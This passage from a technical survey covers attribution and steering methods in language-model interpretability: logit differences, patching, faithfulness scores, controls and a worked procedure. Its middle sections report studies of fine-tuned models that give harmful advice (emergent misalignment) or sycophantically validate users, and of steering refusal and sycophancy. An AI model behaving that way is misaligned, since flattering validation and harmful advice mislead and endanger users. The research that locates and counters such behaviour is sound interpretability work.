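The first row can't separate the two explanations, because letter and meaning go together. In every other row the letter effect is larger, by 1.95 to 4.04. When two labels swap letters, following the letter automatically counts as moving against the meaning for that pair. The researchers found that leaving out those pairs did not change the result.

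They also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect did not depend mainly on an option's place in the list. It was weaker with the new symbols, but a push towards C partly carried over to Z and 3, so the direction isn't tied to the token "C" alone. In this larger test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, by 2.20 to 1.55, while the other three models still followed the letter.

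### Why the letter dominates

Gao and colleagues traced the effect to the gradients of letter differences. At the position just before the answer, they computed

g = ∂(z_A − z_B) / ∂h

where h is the residual stream, and did the same for the other pairs of letters. These are the gradients that logit attribution uses when the target and comparison tokens are answer letters. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of the gradients' squared length. The researchers split each steering direction into the part that lies in this small space and the rest.

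The part of the steering direction inside the space had only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest produced 1.0%. The linear estimate roughly predicts this, because a change perpendicular to g has no first-order effect. Predicted and actual changes correlated reasonably well, at 0.83 for the strength used for steering and 0.96 for a quarter of that strength.

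A component that writes along these directions gets a high score for "C minus A" whatever C means. That doesn't make the score wrong, since the model has to turn a judgement of "expected" into the letter C at some point. But the score can't show whether the component helped form the judgement or only helped produce the letter.

The position of a component gives some indication. When the researchers built the direction from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, the letter effect fell by 98%. The shift towards the original meaning was also close to zero, so using the earlier position did not isolate the judgement.

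A more useful remedy is to average over letter assignments. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit of A, and adds 0.5 to whichever letter means "agree". When A means "agree", its score for A minus B is 2.5. When B means "agree", its score for B minus A is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The average is 0.5, which is the part that follows the meaning. Gao and colleagues similarly averaged steering directions built under all six assignments. The averaged direction followed the meaning more than the letter in three of the four models, while the original direction did so only in Qwen.

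The letter doesn't always have the larger effect. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good, the average effect followed the meaning more closely than the letter under all five reassignments. Those experiments used different layers and strengths, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the difference. An analyst has to reassign the letters to find out which effect is larger.

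Gao and colleagues also tested published steering directions on Llama 2 models, comparing their effects on answer letters and on open-ended replies, which three other language models graded from 0 to 10. The refusal direction raised the letter for refusing by about 3 to 4 units of log-probability, but the refusal grades for written replies changed by −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the letter score fell slightly while the grades rose by 1.11. Only the direction for making things up had effects of the same sign in both tests. The two tests used different steering strengths, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable, but relying on the letters alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about two of the three behaviours.

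### Scoring a whole completion

One way to avoid choosing a token is to explain the probability of an entire reply. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a completion C with tokens c_1 to c_n is

log P(C) = Σ_k log P(c_k | prompt, c_1, …, c_{k−1})

For two completions of the same prompt, the metric becomes

m = log P(C) − log P(C′)

If each completion is one token long, this is the ordinary logit difference. If the completions are longer, any opening tokens they share cancel, because the same tokens follow the same context. For example, "I can't help" and "I can help" share "I" and "can", so the comparison starts at the token after "can". After that token the contexts differ, so the softmax denominators no longer cancel, and tokens that the model predicts confidently have little influence on the gradient.

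Dupre la Tour and Mossing used this approach at OpenAI to look for sparse features behind undesirable replies. They compute their projection-based score at each token t of the prompt from the middle-layer activation a_t, the mean activation ā as the reference, and the gradient g_t of the completion's negative log-probability, which is the loss. In their sign convention, a positive score means the feature made the completion more likely. They average each feature's scores over the prompt's tokens and subtract its score for a completion without the behaviour.

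Both completions follow the same prompt, and later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so a_t is the same for both. The difference between the two scores is therefore

−((g_t − g′_t) · d) ((a_t − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction and g′_t is the gradient for the second completion. A feature that makes both replies more likely to a similar degree has similar gradients for both and mostly cancels.

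Finally, they average over many prompts that elicit the same behaviour, which reduces the influence of any one choice of words. Sparse features make the averaging possible because the same feature can be active in all the prompts, whereas a word in one prompt usually has no counterpart in the next.

The method scores features only at the prompt's tokens, so it misses any feature that first becomes active halfway through a bad reply, even if that feature shapes everything the model writes afterwards.

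### One feature behind two kinds of misbehaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also started to misbehave on unrelated subjects, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. They sampled the model repeatedly to get 35 pairs of acceptable and misaligned replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt, and kept the 100 features with the largest score differences. Many of these features had directions close to the unembedding vectors of words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

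The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, which gave 148 pairs. In both cases the researchers tested each of the top 100 features by steering, either suppressing it in the misbehaving model or adding it to a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the new replies. Many features changed the behaviour in the expected direction.

Their earlier method selected features by how much their activations differed between a misbehaving and a well-behaved model. In both cases, attribution found more features that could steer the behaviour, and the average change was larger. But the methods differed in both how they scored features and what they compared, because attribution used paired replies from one model while the earlier method used two models.

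*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests the scores more directly. It uses four pairs of model and autoencoder to compare gradient estimates with predictions based on how features and outputs vary together across prompts. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the other method did so in 17% to 35%. Features chosen by attribution also had larger ablation effects on new prompts. The output in these tests was the log-probability of a known answer, so the result supports the general approach more than its use on behaviours such as flattery.

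In both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's cases, the same feature had the largest attribution difference and was the strongest for steering the well-behaved model towards the behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political writing, and its direction is close to the unembedding vectors of "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory text, so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature.

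It is hard to think of a single token whose logit would have led to this feature, because bad advice has no standard first word. The steering results show that the feature can cause both behaviours, but not how much of the effect comes from tone. If the misaligned replies were also more dramatic than the acceptable ones, a feature for dramatic writing would score highly whatever the advice was. Pairs of replies matched for tone would help to separate tone from misalignment.

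### Replies to contrasting prompts

Some models never produce both kinds of reply to the same prompt. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, take the second reply from a slightly different prompt instead. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain time in prose and the other asks for verse. To score an attention head, the method:

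1. Generates a reply to each prompt.
2. Runs the prose prompt with the head's output replaced by its output on the verse prompt.
3. Measures the log-probability of the verse reply minus that of the prose reply in this patched run.

The gradient version estimates the effect of the replacement for all heads together:

(a_verse − a_prose) · ∂[log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)] / ∂a

The researchers tested the method on three tasks: making a model refuse, be less sycophantic and write in verse. They used 50 pairs of prompts for each task and three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the highest-ranked heads and counted a reply as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for showing the intended behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent. The table averages the results over models, tasks, steering methods, steering strengths and numbers of heads.

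| How the heads were chosen | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.40 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.40 |
| Classifiers trained on each head's output | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Ablating each head to zero | 0.26 |

The gradient estimate was as useful as exact patching for choosing heads, even though the metric now covered an entire reply. The chosen heads did only modestly better than random ones, partly because some behaviours are easy to steer. For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time. On new datasets, the best combinations succeeded 40% to 80% of the time for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

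Using two prompts brings back a confound that a shared prompt avoids. In one refusal pair, the requests are for instructions to plant a flower and to plant a bomb. A refusal of the second request may well mention explosives or violence, so a head that only carries information about the topic could make that reply more likely. The verse task is better controlled because both prompts contain the same question.

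### Finding the token where an answer goes wrong

Tan and colleagues studied only single tokens, comparing the first wrong token in a failed benchmark answer with a better token. They used AttnLRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the words of the prompt and the model's internal states at each layer.

In one example, Qwen3-0.6B was asked to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and soon wrote a comma. The explanation compared the comma with " and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did not in this model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. The plain gradient was less helpful, and its strongest scores were for words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

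A closer analysis covered 57 failures in following instructions, coding and mathematics. The scores on the prompt's words gave a clue to the error in 34 of them. Tracing the credit through the layers explained some of the other 23, but a substantial share of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, one model correctly worked out that 1.0175 to the 20th power starts with 1.4, but then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. This was a calculation error, which no overlooked word in the prompt would explain.

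Deciding whether an explanation counts as a clue takes judgement. Two annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed the categories, and on 88% of a set of coding failures afterwards. These were also the favourable cases, since they had a clean pair of tokens to compare and most failures did not. On two of the four benchmarks, the lack of a suitable comparison token ruled out about two thirds of the failures.

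When it was clear where to look, the choice of comparison token mattered less. For 12 failures, the researchers tried three other pairs of tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring words stayed the same. Masking words from the top of the ranking down changed the model's choice after fewer than two words on average, compared with 3.7 when the plain gradient ranked them. For mistakes that build up over several steps, Tan and colleagues suggest comparing phrases or whole steps of reasoning.

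### What a one-token score can support

Scores for a single token often partly carry over to the longer text. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) selected parts of Qwen3-8B using only the first token of each answer, such as "2" in "2 * 5", then tested those parts on complete answers. The results were broadly similar for some tasks but worse for one. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports that neighbouring tokens in a reply have similar attribution patterns, but that these change considerably over longer stretches. Steering based on a whole continuation had the strongest effect on average, while steering based on single tokens had noisier effects in the same direction.

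A one-token score is enough when the token itself needs explaining, such as a verb form, a name or a letter that another program will act on. When the token stands for a behaviour, the score is a way to list candidate components with little compute. Evidence that the token predicts the behaviour on similar prompts makes the list more credible, as does a check with reassigned letters, but neither shows that a component on the list affects what the model goes on to write.

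Only a change in the generated replies can show that a component affects the behaviour. In the study of injected thoughts in Gemma, the features with the highest scores for "Yes" had almost no effect on what the model reported.

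## Testing that a component raises one token and not the others

An attribution score predicts what would happen if someone changed a component. To support a claim such as "this head raises 'Paris' above 'Rome'", researchers have to make the change and look at the effect on every token. Three tests cover different parts of the claim:

- **Necessity:** replace the component's activation with a reference activation. The logit difference should fall.
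- **Sufficiency:** copy the component's activation into a run on another prompt, where the model prefers the comparison token. The logit difference should rise.
- **Specificity:** in both experiments, the other tokens should stay about as likely relative to each other as they were before.

A component can pass one test and fail another. The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small nearly fail the necessity test because backup heads take over when those heads are removed. A feature for California would fail the sufficiency test if raising the "Sacramento" logit also required an active feature for capitals.

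### Measuring the effect on other tokens

The logit difference can't test specificity, because it involves only the target and comparison tokens. Suppose the logits of Paris, Rome, Oslo and "the" are 9, 7, 7 and 4. Three different ablations could each reduce the logit difference between Paris and Rome from 2 to 0.

| Effect of the ablation | New logits | Paris minus Rome | Oslo's share of the probability it splits with "the" |
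|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers Paris by 2 | 7, 7, 7, 4 | 0 | 95% (unchanged) |
| Raises Rome by 2 | 9, 9, 7, 4 | 0 | 95% (unchanged) |
| Lowers Paris by 2 and raises "the" by 4 | 7, 7, 7, 8 | 0 | 27% |

The first component raised the logit for Paris, and the second lowered the logit for Rome. Comparing each city's logit with Oslo's distinguishes these two effects. The third component also affected a token unrelated to the claim.

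Raw logits are a poor way to detect such side effects, since an ablation that lowers every logit by 2 changes no probability. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the distribution before the change and q the one after it, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j)

The divergence is zero when nothing changes, but it also includes the change the experimenter wanted. For example, if Paris and Rome swap probabilities of 60% and 20% and all other tokens stay the same, the divergence is 0.44 nats.

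To leave out the intended change, let R be all tokens except the target and the comparison token, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. The divergence within R is

D_R = Σ_{j∈R} q_{j|R} log(q_{j|R} / p_{j|R})

where p_{j|R} is p_j divided by the total probability of R. In the table, D_R is 0 for the first two ablations and 1.66 nats for the third.

### One objective for all the requirements

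Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, combined similar requirements in a single objective. They multiplied activation vectors at many layers and positions by

1 + βα

where α is a learned number for each place and β is a switch. With β = 1 the model should prefer the correct token, and with β = −1 it should prefer the wrong one. If m₊ and m₋ are the correct-minus-wrong logit differences in the two cases and μ is a chosen margin, the training procedure maximises

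−average[max(0, μ − m₊) + max(0, μ + m₋)] − λ_F (KL₊ + KL₋) − λ_M Σ|α|

The first term rewards flipping the answer, the second penalises changes to the output distribution, and the third pushes most of the α values towards zero. The constants λ_F and λ_M set the relative weights of the terms. The KL terms cover the whole vocabulary, so they partly penalise the flip itself. Using D_R instead would avoid this.

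The researchers tested GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on the indirect-object task and on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". For comparison, they learned a vector to add at each place. For one 19-token prompt in the largest GPT-2, this required learning 1,459,200 numbers, while scaling required 912. The two approaches were about equally good at flipping answers without disturbing other tokens, but scaling changed far fewer places.

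Neither approach worked well on new wording. The table shows the first term of the objective for GPT-2 small, with a margin of zero. A score of 0 means the answer always flips both ways, and a score of −2 means the logit differences fall short by a total of 2 on average.

| What the method learns for each place | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed multiplier | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
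| A vector to add | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| A rule that computes the multiplier from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

Stoehr and colleagues also tried using ordinary attribution scores as the multipliers. Scores from activation patching and attribution patching could flip the answer on one prompt about a capital, and also worked on a second prompt. Scores from direct logit attribution did not flip the answer, although they highlighted some of the same places. This is a small demonstration, but using the scores as multipliers tests a ranking more directly than checking whether the highlighted words look sensible.

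### Controls

Removing almost any large set of components harms a model, so a fall in the logit difference means little without a comparison. The usual control is to remove a random set of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also matches component types, so it compares MLP layers with other MLP layers. This matters because MLP layers make up only about 4% of the heads and layers in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of the sets that attribution selects.

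Comparing the chosen set with many random sets shows how unusual its effect is. If the chosen set were no better than random, it would have a larger effect than all of 99 random sets only about 1% of the time. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) instead reports how many standard deviations the chosen set lies from the random average. That number can be huge even when the effect is modest, so it is best to report the size of the effect in logits as well. In *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two GPT-2 heads raised the logit difference on a number-comparison task by only 0.32, yet this was 79.5 standard deviations above random sets. The same heads lowered the logit difference on the indirect-object task by 0.50.

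The most active components are a harder control than random sets, which are easy to beat. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, ranking heads by activation size did better than both gradient methods.

Matched prompts without the task expose components that score highly on everything, such as those in layer 0. A related check is to ablate the components chosen for one task and measure the damage to others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did this for six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose the components using 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. The table shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own components instead of another task's.

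| Units | Chosen with integrated gradients | Chosen with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The sets of heads and layers were important for most of the tasks, but mostly because every task needs them. The neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of them recurred across its prompts. Neurons selected in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of those selected for a typical prompt, compared with roughly 80% to 90% for heads and layers. Ablating the recurring neurons for the indirect-object task did not change its accuracy.

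Testing on held-out prompts guards against choosing components whose scores were high by chance. Comparing against a second set of tokens is another control, and it needs no extra runs because one ablation run gives the logits of the whole vocabulary. If ablating a head reduces the lead of Paris over Rome but not over Oslo, the head probably affects Rome more than Paris.

### Keeping only the chosen components

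Researchers often test whether a set of components is sufficient by replacing everything outside it. They call the result faithfulness:

F = (m_set − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

The three values of m are for the chosen set, for no components and for the full model. A value of 1 means that the set reproduces the full model's logit difference. (Stoehr and colleagues use the same word for leaving other tokens alone.)

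The ratio F is misleading when the full model barely changes m. Suppose the full model changes m by 0.1 on one prompt and by 4 on another, and the chosen set changes it by 2 more than the full model in both cases. F is 21 on the first prompt and 1.5 on the second, although the error is 2 both times. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that such small changes in the full model explain most of the extreme values of F on individual prompts. On one prompt, F was within 0.27 of the ideal with 31 connections but missed it by about 80 when they added more. Reporting the error in logits alongside the ratio avoids the problem.

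The choice of replacement values can also change which set looks best. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large sets using a faithfulness score based on KL divergence, then checked which set more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. On a task about comparing years, the set with the better score matched the full model less often in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. In those 53.4% of pairs, it matched less often by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

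Among sets found by four automatic methods on several tasks, the score ranked the worse set higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts. Some disagreement between the score and the check is inevitable, because KL divergence depends on the whole distribution and the check uses only the top answer. The check was also run with replacements from other prompts, which biases the comparison in favour of such replacements. But when Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96, so the replacements caused many of the errors.

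*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found that changing the metric or the method of altering the prompt could lead to very different conclusions about which components matter.

### How gradient methods rank

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues measures faithfulness at many set sizes and reports the average distance of F from 1, where lower is better. It also reports the average of F itself, which can exceed 1 if the set leaves out components that oppose the right answer. The table averages the results over 11 combinations of model and task, using scores computed with a reference from another prompt. The second column comes from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

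| What the method scores | Distance from the full model | Strength of preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Components, plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Components, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Connections, plain gradient | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Connections, integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| Connections, integrated gradients along the activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
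| Random ranking of connections | 0.72 | not reported |

The plain gradient is almost as good as integrated gradients for reproducing the model's behaviour, but much worse at picking out the connections that favour the right answer. Selecting whole components does badly partly because the benchmark counts every outgoing connection of a component towards the size of the set, so the set reaches its size limit quickly.

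In the 2025 competition based on this benchmark, one team resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. It also made two other changes to how it selected connections. With all three changes, the distance was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task in four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.09 for the plain gradient. Averaging several methods' scores also helped in some cases.

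The benchmark's metric is the logit of the original prompt's right answer minus the logit of the altered prompt's right answer. It doesn't measure effects on any other token, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a component raises one token and not the others.

### Whether the result holds on other prompts

Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task and compared the connections selected from each. When they weighted each step of integrated gradients by its own change in activation, the selections overlapped between samples at least as much as with the popular version, and often more.

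Changing the wording caused larger differences. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and the connections selected for one group barely overlapped with those selected for the other. In one case, connections chosen to encourage a plural verb in one sentence encouraged a singular verb in another when patched.

Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the model works differently on two versions of a task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a set of components chosen on one version still worked on the other. It used 136 pairs of versions, across four tasks and three models, that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs both sets worked on the other version, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. On the indirect-object task, both sets worked in only 3 of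 21 pairs.

A one-way result could mean that the model uses all the same components for the harder version of a task as for the easier one, plus others. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was asked which object is in which box, the set of components chosen for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Mixing prompts from different tasks can hide these differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, a set of connections chosen on addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box questions. A set chosen on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 and 0.70. Rai and colleagues found that nearly all the connections in this set came from the sets chosen on each task separately. High faithfulness on varied prompts is therefore not evidence of a single mechanism.

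Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete set of components for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. That seems too pessimistic as a conclusion about all tasks, since all nine pairs in a test of repeated sequences worked both ways. But researchers should limit their claims to the kinds of prompt they have tested and report results separately for each template.

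The attribution method also affects which components are selected. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the sets found with integrated gradients and with RelP for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and layers, while sets found with integrated gradients for two different tasks shared 56%.

### When there is no single right answer

A logit difference is hard to define when several answers are acceptable. *Beyond Patching* gives the example of factual questions with more than one valid completion, and describes KL divergence from the original output as an alternative. KL divergence requires no comparison token, but it rises whichever way the output changes, so it can't show whether a component makes the right answer more or less likely.

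KL divergence also can't be used with a plain gradient taken on the original run. If p is the fixed original distribution and q is the current one, the derivative of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the logit z_j is q_j − p_j. The two distributions are equal on the original run, so every component scores zero. One has to take the gradient on another prompt or along a path between prompts. If the acceptable answers are known, one can instead use the log-odds of the whole set, which avoid this problem and distinguish components that raise the set from those that lower it.

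The same paper mainly proposes looking for gradient directions that recur across paraphrases. This method uses gradients with respect to the model's weights and doesn't need an altered prompt. With 100 examples in five wordings each, it ranked GPT-2 small's heads about as well as attribution patching did. Its top ten heads for the indirect-object task all belonged to the known circuit.

### A worked procedure

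Suppose an analyst wants to know which attention heads make a model complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

1. **Choose the prompts.** Write several templates and fill them with many countries. Keep the countries whose capital is a single token and which the model usually gets right, and record how many this excludes. Seth and colleagues provide automatic checks for these conditions, and for whether paired prompts have the same number of tokens. Set aside half of the countries and one whole template for testing.
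2. **Choose the comparison tokens.** Pair each country with another and subtract the other capital's logit, such as "Rome" for France and Italy. This asks how the model picks the right capital, and leaves out why it names a capital at all. As a second comparison, use the average of all the other capitals.
3. **Choose the reference activation.** Use each head's mean over prompts about many countries, which removes the information about France without adding information about Italy.
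4. **Score the heads.** Multiply each head's difference from its mean by the gradient of the logit difference, and average over the selection prompts. Resample the countries and drop heads whose average score often changes sign.
5. **Check the shortlist.** As with AtP*, treat the scores as a filter. Ablate the 20 highest-scoring heads one at a time, choose a final set, and don't change it afterwards.
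6. **Test necessity.** On the held-out countries, replace the whole set with its means and save all the logits. Ablating the heads together reduces the risk that one makes up for another.
7. **Test sufficiency.** Copy the heads' outputs from the France prompt into the Italy prompt, and see how far "Paris" rises relative to "Rome".
8. **Test specificity.** Compute D_R for both experiments. Then ablate the same heads on prompts that mention the countries but don't ask for a capital, such as "The people who live in France are", and check that the right answer doesn't suffer there too.
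9. **Run the controls.** Repeat the tests with 99 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer, and with the most active heads.

The results for a set of five heads might look like this, with invented numbers. The full model's average logit difference is 4.0.

| Measurement | Chosen heads | Random sets (average, highest) | Most active heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when ablated, held-out countries | 2.4 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.5 |
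| The same, against the average capital | 2.2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rise when copied to the paired prompt | 1.9 | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D_R when ablated, in nats | 0.03 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Fall when ablated, held-out template | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.5 |

These numbers would support the claim that the five heads help the model pick the right capital in the templates used for selection. The effect holds for new countries and for both comparisons, and the heads have little effect on other tokens. On the held-out template, the effect is only slightly larger than the best random set's, so the claim shouldn't extend to other wordings. The report should give the results for each template separately, along with the prompts, comparison tokens, reference activation and number of excluded countries, since changing any of these could change the list of heads.
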